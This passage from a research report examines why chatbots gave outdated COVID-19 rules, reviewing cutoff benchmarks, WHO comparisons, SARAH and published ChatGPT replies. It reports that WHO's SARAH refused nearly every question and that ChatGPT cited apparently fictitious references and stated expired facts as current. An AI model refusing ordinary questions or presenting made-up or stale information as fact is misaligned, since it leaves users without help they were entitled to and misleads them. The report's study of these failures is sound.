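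They suggest this is because people rating answers today reward present-day views. They also mention that recent opinion is easier to find online than older opinion, but they tested neither explanation. If the first is correct, raters who had stopped wearing masks might mark down an answer that insisted on them, and the chatbot's answers would shift toward the raters' views.

This result may not carry over to COVID-19, for several reasons. The survey takes place about every five years, so it can't separate the views of 2021 from those of 2023. Liu and colleagues also included only countries whose opinions the model already matched about as well as a worldwide average did. They chose those countries using the most recent round, which may have biased the comparison towards that round. A model can also reflect current attitudes to family life and still give an old isolation period, which is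 advice that stopped applying on a definite date.

### What newer models know about 2023 and later

A model can also miss a change because it was trained on little text about the relevant months. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which a model's scores dropped sharply.

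| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | April 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023 | September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | None |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 | May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 | December 2024 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on events after that. It declined to answer much more often in each later period. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers pretrain a model on text up to one date and later add a smaller amount of newer text.

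At least a dozen of the models, including some from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, have their first drop in February 2023. A change in question difficulty could explain the shared date, although Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o show no drop then. If the pattern is real, these models have better knowledge of the period of COVID-19 restrictions than of the period after it. The public health emergency expired three months after the first drop, and CDC replaced five-day isolation a year after it.

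GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has a stated cutoff four months after the isolation change, but its knowledge of the news falls off six months before the change. A user who relied on the stated date would expect the new advice but might well get the old advice. Asking the model for its cutoff would not have helped, because it gave September 2021. However, major health guidance gets far more coverage than most of the events in the test, so a model may know about it even in a period that its training text covers poorly.

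*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can also fall up to a few months after the stated one. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) allows for a gradual decline in accuracy by estimating both the month when a model's accuracy on financial facts starts to fall and the month when it levels off. Both the dates and the precision of the estimates vary from model to model.

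The example closest to an expired COVID-19 rule is a single exchange about lead. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on outdated US workplace standards, which allow higher levels, and did not warn that its information might be old. The European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model could not have given the new limit, but it could have warned that such limits change.

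A lack of recent training text cannot explain every outdated answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists a reported cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5, six months after the CDC dropped five-day isolation and later than every other change in the US timeline. If that date is accurate and GPT-5 still presented one of those restrictions as current, the cause would more likely be the balance of older and newer text in its training data, or its post-training.

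## ChatGPT compared with the World Health Organization, and WHO's own chatbot

Wang and colleagues, whose paper is the source for ChatGPT's September 2021 cutoff, compared ChatGPT's answers with WHO's on 487 questions from WHO's website. ChatGPT scored well, especially when running on GPT-4. But the scores measure agreement with WHO, whose advice changed during the pandemic, so a high score does not show that an answer was up to date.

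### How the comparison worked

Wang and colleagues collected 487 COVID-19 questions and answers from WHO's public advice, covering basic facts, transmission, prevention, vaccination and travel. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The answers probably date from spring 2023, when the US public health emergency was ending, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and the journal received the paper on 8 June.

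Two clinicians from major Chinese hospitals then scored every answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness, relevance and clarity, using WHO's answer as the reference. They saw the answers in random order and did not know which version had produced each one. For accuracy, a 3 meant the answer had a few errors, a 4 meant it was mostly correct and a 5 meant it was completely correct.

| Average score | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 |
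|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.47 | 4.15 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 4.47 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.56 |
| Clarity | 3.49 | 4.09 |
| Text similarity to WHO's answer (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.85 |

GPT-4 did better on all four scales, and the differences were statistically significant. The two clinicians scored consistently with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, was 0.94 for the older version and 0.92 for the newer one. But if the reference is out of date, both raters will make the same mistake, so their agreement does not help. The raters may also have been less independent than the design suggests, because the appendices label their scores KG and QL, which match the initials of two of the paper's authors, Kai Gao and Qianyang Liu.

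The last row of the table comes from BERT, an older language model that converts a text into a list of numbers. Wang and colleagues compared the list for each ChatGPT answer (A) with the list for WHO's answer (B), using cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides to adjust for the lists' lengths. Two identical texts score 1. The score reflects subject and wording, not whether either text is true. "You must wear a mask on the train" and "You no longer have to wear a mask on the train" share most of their words and would probably score as similar. The paper also gives no baseline, such as the similarity between ChatGPT's answer and WHO's answer to a different question, so it is hard to tell how good 0.83 is.

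Wang and colleagues found that both versions of ChatGPT gave the same advice as WHO on what to do about COVID-19 symptoms. Neither could describe Omicron, though GPT-4 listed the variants in its training data and the kinds of mutation that might follow. Both could name COVID-19 drugs but could not give standard doses. Almost none of the answers cited a source, so users had no link or date to help them check whether the advice still applied.

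### Why a high score does not show that advice was current

WHO's advice on masks shows how much the reference answers could change. At a briefing on 30 March 2020, WHO officials did not recommend masks for healthy members of the public (Lacina, 2020). WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) advice for the public*, last updated in December 2021, told people to make masks a normal part of being around others. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2023), a question-and-answer page from 12 October 2023, is narrower. It recommends masks in crowded, enclosed or poorly ventilated places, for people who are ill or have been exposed, and in public for those who are at least 60 or have certain health conditions. It advises everyone else to weigh their own risk.

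The table shows how a rater using each version would probably have judged a chatbot answer telling every user to wear a mask around other people.

| WHO's advice as of | Likely judgement of "everyone should wear a mask around others" |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Wrong |
| December 2021 | Correct |
| October 2023 | Partly correct, too broad |

Wang and colleagues do not give dates for the WHO answers they used. They describe the site as professionally reviewed and updated, but an agency with hundreds of answers will not revise them all at once, so some may have been written during the emergency. If ChatGPT repeated an expired restriction that was still on WHO's page, the clinicians would have had reason to score its answer highly.

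Old wording also remains on sites other than WHO's. Italy's national health institute has a summary of WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* that uses earlier wording and presents masks as part of a "Do it all!" approach, alongside distancing and avoiding crowds. The summary refers readers to WHO for the full text, but the October 2023 version no longer contains that phrase. A web crawl that collected both pages would give a model two versions of the same advice, much like the outdated Wikipedia copies that Cheng and colleagues found.

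On its October 2023 page, WHO still recommended masks in crowded indoor spaces, five months after it ended the international emergency. A chatbot that gave this advice in the spring of 2023 was therefore not necessarily out of date.

WHO's answers rarely settle questions about local law, because the agency writes for the whole world. For example, a passenger in May 2023 might have asked whether she had to wear a mask on a flight from Chicago to Denver. The answer was no, because the federal order had ended about a year earlier. A reply that recommended a mask in any crowded, enclosed space would have agreed with WHO but left her unsure whether the airline could turn her away. Wang and colleagues did not test questions about the rules in a particular place and time.

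The agencies' advice on distancing also differs. On the October 2023 page, WHO tells people who exercise to keep at least one metre from others, while CDC's long-standing figure was six feet, or about 1.8 metres. An answer that gave the CDC figure would therefore differ from WHO's reference, though not necessarily because it repeated an expired restriction. An answer could also earn full marks for matching WHO's figure while differing from US advice.

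Averages can also hide a small group of bad answers. Suppose that 20 of the 487 answers presented an expired restriction as current, and that raters with an up-to-date reference gave each of them 1 point for accuracy instead of 5. The average would fall by

(20 × 4) / 487 = 0.16 points

GPT-4's accuracy score would drop from 4.15 to about 3.99, still well above GPT-3.5's. The 20 is invented, and the true number could be higher, lower or zero, because Wang and colleagues do not report separate scores for masks, distancing, travel or testing.

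Wang and colleagues published their prompts, ChatGPT's answers and both clinicians' scores as appendices to the paper. A researcher could use these for a better test by rescoring the answers on masks, travel and testing against the rules and recommendations that applied in spring 2023. The researcher would first need to establish where the questions came from, because the acknowledgements credit ChatGPT with generating them, whereas the methods section attributes them to WHO.

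### Later studies with older reference answers

A similar test of newer chatbots used an even older reference. *A Comparative Study of the Accuracy and Readability of Responses* (2025), by researchers at two universities in Guilin, China, put 53 questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Ernie Bot. The questions and reference answers came from a CDC guide dated August 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available in the United States. CDC changed its isolation advice twice between the guide and the study.

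The researchers defined accuracy as text similarity to the guide, measured with SimHash, which reduces each text to a short code and compares the codes. Kimi scored 0.646, ChatGPT 0.63, Ernie Bot 0.627 and Gemini 0.59. By this measure, a chatbot that repeated the isolation advice of 2020 would tend to score higher than one that gave the advice of 2025. Gemini's low score is not evidence of newer advice, however, because length and style also affect similarity.

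They also asked 54 people, most of them undergraduates, to rate the answers to five of the questions, including how consistent they were with CDC guidance. Gemini again came last, at 3.67 out of 5, and ChatGPT came first, at 4.15. The researchers took the similar ranking as support for the automatic measure, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because the raters compared the answers with the same 2020 text.

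An old reference matters less when the facts are stable. Deiana, Dettori and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, tested ChatGPT on 11 common misconceptions about vaccines, using WHO answers from October 2020 as the reference. Two experts, who knew which version of ChatGPT had produced each answer, judged the answers 85.4% accurate overall. The questions covered topics such as whether better hygiene had already defeated most diseases, and the correct answers did not change between 2020 and 2023.

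The lowest scores in that study were for a question about hepatitis B that reads like a follow-up to the previous question on WHO's page, but ChatGPT received it without that context. The same could have happened with some of the 487 questions that Wang and colleagues asked it in separate conversations, which would have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to the age of the training text.

### A missing drug and an expired rule

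The failure to describe Omicron comes from missing knowledge, while advice to follow an expired restriction comes from outdated knowledge. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) contains a clear example of missing knowledge that is harder to spot than the Omicron case.

The researchers, most of them at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, tested models for drafting doctors' replies to patients. They selected ten messages that patients had sent in the first week of March 2023, and a doctor rewrote them to protect privacy. ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and two models that the team had fine-tuned on local messages wrote replies. Four primary care doctors then rated these replies and the real ones without knowing who or what had written them.

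In one message, a vaccinated patient reported testing positive for COVID-19 that day and having a cough, a dry throat, tiredness and a slight headache, and asked what else might help. The real reply asked when the symptoms had started, because patients need to start Paxlovid, an antiviral drug, within five days of their first symptoms. ChatGPT's replies did not mention the drug. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because Paxlovid became available in December 2021, three months after ChatGPT's training data ended.

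ChatGPT still received the highest ratings overall. Of the 20 top-rated replies in the study, 12 came from its two versions and one from a doctor. A reply can be clear, kind and mostly accurate but leave out the fact that matters most in the next few days. However, the evidence about Paxlovid comes from a single message, and the explanation is the researchers' inference.

The two kinds of error can overlap, since a model with no information about the ruling against the travel mask order would probably give an expired rule.

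| Case | What the training text contained | What the user would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| "What is Omicron?", text to September 2021 | Nothing on the variant | A reply that cannot describe it |
| Treatment after a positive test, same cutoff | Nothing on Paxlovid's availability | Reasonable advice without the drug |
| Masks on planes, same cutoff | The order, but not its end | An expired rule stated as current |
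| Masks on planes, text to 2023 | The order and its end | The old rule or the new position |

The Omicron question mentions the subject the model lacks information about, but the patient in the Vanderbilt study did not mention Paxlovid, and someone who had never heard of the drug would not notice that the answer left it out. Adding text about Paxlovid would probably fix the treatment answer, because there is no older advice about the drug to contradict it. To fix the answer about the mask order, the new text would also have to outweigh two years of text that presents masks as compulsory.

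Recent training text can also reflect old prescribing habits. In another message, a patient asked for medicine in case of diarrhoea on a trip to Mexico, and one model-written reply recommended ciprofloxacin. The 2024 edition of CDC's travel health guide recommends azithromycin as an alternative to the group of drugs that includes ciprofloxacin. Liu and colleagues checked their training data, mainly messages from 2022 and early 2023, and found doctors who had departed from the guideline and patients who had asked for a particular drug. In this report's terms, the model had learned the practice rather than the recommendation. Liu and colleagues add that retraining changes a model's advice only if enough of the text reflects the new guideline.

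### WHO's chatbot, SARAH

In April 2024 WHO released its own chatbot, SARAH (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), a prototype "digital health promoter" that could talk to users in eight languages (WHO, 2024). It appeared on screen as a woman who responded to the user's facial expressions. Its predecessor, Florence, had provided basic information about COVID-19 and tobacco since 2021, but WHO presented SARAH mainly as a source of advice on healthy habits and mental health.

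SARAH ran on GPT-3.5, whose training data had ended 31 months before the launch. Nix (2024), in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*, a Bloomberg report, described three failures:

- SARAH told a user that lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was still in clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved it in January 2023.
- It could not immediately give details from a recent WHO report on hepatitis deaths, and did so only after a second prompt to check the agency's website.
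- It gave no answer when a radiologist asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC.

None of these concerned COVID-19 rules. The lecanemab answer is the closest to an expired restriction, because it had been true in September 2021 but SARAH presented it as current. The hepatitis case suggests SARAH could reach newer information on WHO's site but did not always use it. WHO told Bloomberg it was checking whether updates arrived late.

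WHO warned on its website that SARAH's answers might not always be accurate. It also programmed the chatbot to avoid subjects outside the agency's remit, including questions about specific drugs, and to refer many users to a doctor or a WHO page. These restrictions reduce the risk of outdated advice but also make the chatbot less useful. Nover reported in *WHO can succeed at AI?* that SARAH declined to answer when staff at GZERO Media, a news and analysis company, asked whether COVID was still dangerous. He saw no noticeable mistakes in that test, mainly because SARAH refused almost every question. Neither report includes a question about mask, isolation or testing rules, so neither shows how well SARAH handled those subjects.

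Three ethicists at the University of Zurich later argued that a chatbot like SARAH could reduce public trust in health agencies, according to the university's *New study highlights ethical challenges in AI-driven public health communication*. They were concerned about transparency, accountability and the loss of human contact. An outdated rule from WHO's chatbot could also reduce trust, since users would reasonably take it as WHO's current position.

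On its *S.A.R.A.H* web page, WHO describes the chatbot in the past tense as a research prototype that is "not currently in active public deployment". WHO gives no date for the withdrawal and does not link it to the errors that Bloomberg reported.

### What newer chatbots do differently

GPT-3.5 and the first version of GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these results describe chatbots as they were in 2023 and early 2024. Newer models have later training cutoffs, and many include text about Omicron, Paxlovid and the end of the travel mask order. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can also search the web and link to the pages they used, which addresses the lack of sources that Wang and colleagues criticised.

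Even when a chatbot searches the web, the dates of its sources need checking. WHO's October 2023 page on masks is still online and gives its recommendations in the present tense, under a notice that WHO no longer updates the page. A chatbot that summarised the recommendations without the notice would give users 2023 advice with a link to WHO.

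## What ChatGPT told users in spring 2023

A few writers published ChatGPT's replies about COVID-19 in April and May 2023, around the end of the federal emergency. These replies show what a person who asked about masks or distancing might have read, which the average scores from Wang and colleagues do not. Most recommend masks, distancing and clean hands. None describes these measures as still legally required, so the replies are weaker evidence that ChatGPT presented expired restrictions as current than they may seem.

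### The published answers

In April 2023 the blogger Lambert Strether asked two chatbots "Is Covid Airborne?" and graded the replies on the website Naked Capitalism. He used a Twitter account called ChatGPTbot instead of ChatGPT's own site because he did not want to give OpenAI his phone number. He then asked Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4 and cited web pages in footnotes.

ChatGPTbot answered yes. It said the virus spreads through droplets, aerosols, close contact and contaminated surfaces, and recommended masks, physical distancing and handwashing. Strether gave the answer a D-minus. He considered infection from surfaces an early-2020 belief that later evidence had not supported, and he criticised the reply for leaving out open windows, air filters and carbon dioxide monitors. He also attacked the six-foot rule, though the bot, as he quotes it, said only "physical distancing". He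 concluded that the bot's training text on COVID-19 was weighted heavily towards 2020.

His main complaint was that the advice was too weak. He thought the right answer was to wear a mask at all times, which went further than the CDC's advice to the general public that April. The reply may therefore contain an outdated account of how the virus spreads, but not an outdated rule. Bing's replies make it less certain that even the account was outdated. They mentioned open windows and masks but also told him to keep his hands clean, and their footnotes cited New Jersey's state website and Quartz, a business news site. If Bing was drawing on pages that were online that month, the handwashing advice could have come from them.

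*Curious Questions About Covid-19 Pandemic with ChatGPT* (Tekinay, 2023), submitted to a biomedical engineering journal on 11 April, reports a longer exchange with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Tekinay asked it for popular questions about COVID-19, then asked it to answer the ten it produced. One question was how to prevent the disease and why masks and social distancing were important. ChatGPT replied that "mask wearing, social distancing and hand hygiene measures should be taken", and did not distinguish between a crowded hospital and an empty park, or between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

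Its answer about the return to normal life sounds more dated. ChatGPT said it was difficult to give an exact date and that the timing depended on vaccination rates and new variants, but most requirements in the United States had been gone for the better part of a year. Its answer about variants did not name any. When Tekinay asked whether it had anything to add, it began by saying the pandemic was "still ongoing", which was not clearly wrong because WHO did not end its international emergency until 5 May. Tekinay edited the text, so some of the wording may be his.

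*ChatGPT's Work Lacks Transparency and That Is a Problem* (Price, 2023) describes a similar experiment. Carter Price, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, had received a set of questions about the pandemic and wanted to see how ChatGPT would handle them. The UPI news agency published his column, including ChatGPT's full reply, on 8 May, three days before the federal emergency expired. Price had asked, "What are some key take aways from the COVID-19 pandemic?" ChatGPT gave five, on public health infrastructure, scientific research, inequality, global cooperation and personal responsibility. Under personal responsibility, it wrote that masks, distancing and hand hygiene "can all help reduce the transmission of the virus".

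Price did not object to that sentence, but he disputed the first point because many poor countries with weak health systems had fared well, largely thanks to their younger populations. When he asked for sources, ChatGPT gave three references that appeared to be fictitious. He worried most that the text read smoothly and seemed reasonable, but readers could not trace where any of it came from. They would have had the same difficulty finding out whether the advice on masks was from 2020 or 2023.

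The last published exchange comes from a letter in a surgical journal, *WHO declares the end of the COVID-19 global health emergency* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers questioned GPT-4 just after WHO's announcement. The model's training text ended long before then, so their question presumably told it the news. According to the letter, GPT-4 answered that the disease could still threaten health and gave nine long-term recommendations, including vaccination, surveillance and "public health measures". The letter does not list those measures. The researchers agreed with GPT-4 that testing and local responses to outbreaks were still necessary, and WHO had published its own long-term plan two days before ending the emergency. Calls for continued vigilance were therefore common among experts that month.

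### The warning about September 2021

ChatGPT sometimes warned users that its information was out of date. In *Artificial intelligence models for pre-travel consultation and advice*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues (2023), infectious disease doctors in Singapore, asked ChatGPT common questions from travellers and compared its answers with CDC's travel health guide and a commercial travel medicine database. When they asked whether a traveller needed a COVID-19 vaccination, ChatGPT said that its information on COVID-19 was from September 2021 and did not include the latest recommendations.

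ChatGPT gave the same kind of warning about subjects unrelated to the pandemic. *Can a robot book your holiday?*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that ChatGPT wrongly said there were no direct flights from Birmingham to the Greek island of Kefalonia. The reply mentioned the cutoff and advised checking with airlines. In *Travel Outlook*, an article for the travel-risk company Riskline, Gualdi describes asking what an Italian passport holder needed to enter Japan. ChatGPT correctly said that the traveller did not need a visa, offered little else of use, and advised checking official sources.

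The replies that Price and Tekinay printed contain no such warning. All three travel questions depended on current facts, while Price's question was about lessons and most of Tekinay's were about the disease in general. ChatGPT may have added the warning mainly when a question obviously called for recent information, although half a dozen replies are too few to establish that. If so, the warning would tend to be missing from outdated general advice, where users were least likely to suspect a problem.

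Even when the warning appears, it does not identify which part of the answer has changed. Suppose a traveller in May 2023 had read that masks were compulsory on planes as of September 2021. This true statement would have given her a reason to check for changes, but she would still have had to find out that the order had ended. Someone who skipped the first line of a long reply would have come away with the old rule.

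*AI (ChatGPT) Travel Planning Tools Deficient, Erroneous* (Stewart, 2023) quotes a GPT model's outdated statement about US mortgages: "Today, the average rate is around 3.5%." The quoted text contains no warning that the figure might be out of date. Stewart put the actual rate at 6.8%, a difference of $609 a month on a $300,000 loan. Presenting an expired COVID-19 restriction as current is the same kind of error, because it also uses the present tense for a situation that has ended.

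Stewart, a travel blogger, also routinely tested tools built on GPT by asking them to write a post about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many wrote that ten years had passed, but when he asked directly how many years it had been, they answered about two decades. He suspected that the tools wrote as if it were 2011 because so much text had been produced for the tenth anniversary. Van Adrichem and colleagues later found a similar gap between the year a model states and the year its verbs imply. Stewart remarked that travellers were still wearing masks on planes in September 2021, but he did not publish any tool's answer about masks.

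### Collections of real conversations

A blogger, a business student, a mathematician and a few doctors are not typical users, and they chose which conversations to publish. Two public collections are much larger. WildChat contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, held through a free website from April 2023 onwards. It includes the time of each exchange and the user's approximate location. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023.

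Whether a reply about masks on trains is right can depend on the date and the city. A researcher could pick out the questions about COVID-19, find the rules that applied to each user that day, and check the replies against them. A search for "mask" would also return questions about programming and Halloween costumes, so someone would have to sort the results by hand. The people who used these sites were mostly trying out chatbots. The WildChat site used OpenAI's models through an API, so its replies may differ from those on ChatGPT's own site.

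### Why one answer cannot show the cause

Strether and Stewart both blamed old training text, which is a reasonable explanation. A model trained mostly on text from 2020 and 2021 would probably list masks, distancing and handwashing together, because they appeared together so often in writing from those years.

Post-training could produce the same reply, because human raters may prefer cautious health answers. A commenter on Strether's post suggested that OpenAI had probably checked ChatGPT's COVID-19 answers before release. If so, the reply might reflect what experts approved more than what the web contained.

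The wording of a question may also prompt advice about precautions. Tekinay's question assumed that masks and distancing were important, but ChatGPT had written that question, so the cause can't be assigned entirely to the user or the model. Price asked about the lessons of the pandemic, and any historian answering that would mention masks. People also tend to recommend precautions when asked such questions. When Michigan Public (2023) published advice in January on avoiding COVID-19 on a flight, it quoted a researcher who worked on a 2021 Harvard study and who recommended a window seat and open air vents. The study had found that masks, cabin air and distancing during boarding worked best in combination.

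Ngiam and colleagues provide the best evidence that the wording of the question matters. When they asked ChatGPT how to avoid falling ill overseas, it did not mention COVID-19 precautions. It did so only when they asked about the disease directly. They suggest this is because COVID-19 was not traditionally part of travel advice. Their result fits the earlier guess that a question that didn't name the disease would draw older advice, but they tested only one chatbot and asked each question once.

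Another possibility is that the advice was still current. WHO advised travellers to wear a well-fitting mask, keep their distance where feasible and clean their hands regularly. The U.S. Department of Transportation noted that CDC still recommended masks on flights after the requirement had ended. ChatGPT told Price that such measures can help, and agencies that had dropped every mandate could have agreed.

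Old training text, cautious tuning and a leading question all make the same reply likely, so the reply alone is not evidence for one over another. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again might have produced a reply about ventilation. Repeating the question today would not help, because OpenAI has since replaced the models that ran ChatGPT in spring 2023.

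### A comparison that would separate the causes

The comparison described here is this report's own design and has no results yet. It would use open models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, so researchers can question the same version years later. Two suitable models are Llama 2, whose training text ends in September 2022, and Llama 3.1, whose training text ends in December 2023. Meta published both with and without post-training.

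It is most informative to ask a model about rules that began late as well as rules that ended. From November 2021 until May 2023, for example, most foreign visitors who flew to the United States had to show proof of vaccination. A model that gives more weight to text from 2020 and early 2021 would tend to miss this requirement and give advice that was too lax. A model tuned to be cautious would tend to mention it, but might also add requirements that did not exist.

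| Question, with the date it assumes | Correct answer | Too strict | Too lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on a flight from Chicago to Denver, mid-May 2023 | Not required, but CDC advises one | The law requires a mask | No agency advises a mask |
| Test before a flight from Paris to New York, July 2022 | Not required, but CDC advises one | The law requires a test | No agency advises a test |
| Proof of vaccination for a French tourist flying to New York, April 2023 | Required | She also needs a negative test | She needs no proof |

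Some late rules would make poor questions for checking whether a model's knowledge is current. In early 2023, the CDC required air passengers arriving from China, Hong Kong or Macau to show a negative test or proof of recovery. It dropped the requirement on 10 March, according to the Department of Transportation. A model that knew only the general test rule of 2021 would still answer correctly for a passenger from Shanghai in February 2023, because the new rule happened to match the old one.

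The researcher would ask each question with no date or place, with the date, with the place, and with both. Local mask rules ended at different times, so some questions have no single correct answer without a place, and a reply that rules vary by city should count as correct. The researcher would also vary the wording, asking either how to stay safe from COVID-19 on the flight or what the law requires.

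| Comparison | If old text is the cause | If cautious tuning is the cause | If the question is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that began late | Too lax | Correct or too strict | Varies with the wording |
| Same model before and after post-training | Similar errors in both | More strict answers after it | Similar errors in both |
| "How do I stay safe?" and "What does the law require?" | Expired rules in reply to both | Extra precautions in reply to both | Precautions mainly in reply to the first |
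| Date and place added | Fewer expired rules, if the text covers the change | Little change | Little change |

These are tendencies, and several causes may operate at once. Post-training can also pass on old advice if the example answers are old, which would look like caution in the second row. Rules that began late also help distinguish these two causes, since old examples would make a model too lax about those rules, while a general preference for caution would not.

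Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 can be compared on the vaccination requirement. It ended on 12 May 2023, after Llama 2's training text stops and seven months before Llama 3.1's does. If both models answered that a tourist in June 2023 needed proof of vaccination, missing training text could explain only Llama 2's error. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size and post-training, and because Pęzik and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's knowledge of the news weakens from February 2023. Models without post-training also tend to continue a question instead of answering it, so the researcher would first have to show them a few sample questions and answers on subjects other than health.

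### Scoring the answers

Two people who did not know which model wrote each answer would score it as correct, too strict, too lax or unclear. They would judge statements about the law separately from advice. A cautious model may write either "CDC recommends a mask" or "you must wear a mask", but only the second was wrong for a domestic flight in May 2023. Answers that attach an old rule to an old date, as ChatGPT's warning did, would have their own category.

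The reference answers also need care, because reliable organisations make mistakes and leave old pages online. RAND's *The End of the U.S. COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2023), a newsletter sent on the day the emergency declaration expired, dates the declaration to 13 March 2020. A separate national emergency was declared on that date; the health secretary had declared the public health emergency in January. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Frequently Asked Questions* still says that CDC recommends travellers wear a mask throughout their journey, below a notice that the site remains online "for historical purposes only". A researcher who copied the answer without the notice would include an expired recommendation in the test.

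Strict and lax answers need separate counts, as an example with invented figures shows. If a researcher asks two models 20 questions about rules that had ended and 20 about rules that began late, and repeats each question five times, each model gives 100 answers to each type of question.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ended rules, too strict | 60 | 55 |
| Ended rules, too lax | 0 | 0 |
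| Late rules, too strict | 5 | 40 |
| Late rules, too lax | 45 | 5 |
| All errors, out of 200 | 110 | 100 |

The models have similar overall error rates, 55% and 50%. But Model A is too strict about rules that had ended and too lax about rules that began late, as a model relying on old text would be. Model B is too strict about both, which suggests caution. If adding the date and place then cut Model A's strict answers about ended rules from 60 to 35, but Model B's only from 55 to 52, that would support these explanations. A researcher who asked only about ended rules, the subject of most complaints about outdated advice, would have seen 60 against 55 and learned almost nothing about the cause.

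Repeating a question five times does not give five independent pieces of evidence. For a proportion p measured on n independent answers, the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move the result, is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.60 and n = 100, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If a model gives the same answer all five times, there are effectively only 20 answers, and the standard error rises to about 11 points. Model A's true rate could then easily be 45% or 75% instead of 60%. The models' rates of lax answers on late rules, 45% and 5%, would still differ by more than three times the standard error of that difference (about 12 points), so 20 questions of each kind could distinguish two models that differed this much.

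## Models playing survey respondents at different stages of the pandemic

Adding a date to a question helps only if the model associates different attitudes and habits with different dates. Researchers have tested something close to this by giving a model a description of a stage of the pandemic and a person's profile, then asking it to answer a survey question as that person. They can compare its answers with what real people said at the time.

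Most of this research is about whether models could replace expensive surveys, but it is also relevant to outdated advice, because many questions about COVID-19 are about what people actually do. Someone who asked in the summer of 2023 whether colleagues would expect a mask at a meeting needed to know what people were doing that summer. A model that treated pandemic attitudes as unchanging would give the same answer for 2021 and 2023.

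### Vaccine intentions in four periods of 2020

In *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025) compared four open models with answers from March 2020 to January 2021 in the Understanding America Study, a survey panel run by the University of Southern California. The models were Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, Mistral AI's Ministral, and Galactica, a model designed for scientific text.

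Each prompt described a person by age, gender, race, income, education and how often they had worried about their health in the past two weeks. It also summarised one quarter of 2020 in a few sentences. The summary for April to June covered lockdowns, unemployment and overwhelmed hospitals, and the one for October to December covered the presidential election and the first vaccine authorisations. The prompt then asked whether the model would get a coronavirus vaccine once one was available to the public, and the model answered yes or no. The researchers took the majority of three answers to each prompt.

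The paper confusingly defines "vaccine acceptance" as the percentage of answers in which the person would *not* get vaccinated, so a higher figure means more reluctance. The researchers call the same figures "hesitancy" when they discuss the results, which confirms this reading.

| Period of 2020 | Reluctant in the survey | Closest model | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | About 25% | Llama 3 | Galactica, Ministral | None reported |
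| April to June | Slightly higher | Llama 3 | Galactica, Gemma 2 | None reported |
| July to September | Above 40% | Gemma 2 | Galactica, Ministral | Llama 3 |
| October to December | Below 40% | Ministral | Galactica, Gemma 2 | Llama 3 |

No model tracked reluctance accurately through the whole year. Llama 3 was close while reluctance was low but underestimated it after it rose. Galactica overestimated it in all four periods. Khaokaew and colleagues suggest that post-training pushed Llama 3 towards socially desirable answers and that Galactica's scientific training text stressed uncertainty and risk, but they did not test either explanation.

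A model can match the survey in one period by coincidence. Suppose the survey figures for the four quarters were 25%, 28%, 42% and 38%, which are rough stand-ins. A model that always answered 40% would be off by 15 and 12 points in the first two quarters but by only 2 points in each of the last two, so it would look accurate from July onwards even though its answer never changed. Comparing changes between quarters is a better test, because it would show that the model's answer stayed the same while the survey figure rose by 14 points from the second quarter to the third.

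The summaries gave the models little help in predicting that change. The July to September summary mentioned a possible second wave and vaccines in late-stage trials, which could both suggest that people would be keener on a vaccine, but actual reluctance rose. To predict the rise, a model had to have learned from its training text how people felt that summer.

The models did respond strongly to some details in the prompt. Khaokaew and colleagues divided the lowest group's vaccine refusal rate by the highest group's, so a score of 1 means no difference between groups. For education, Gemma 2 scored 0.061, which means that if 80% of its simulated people at one level of education had refused the vaccine, only about 5% at another level would have. Llama 3 scored 0.614 and Galactica 0.941.

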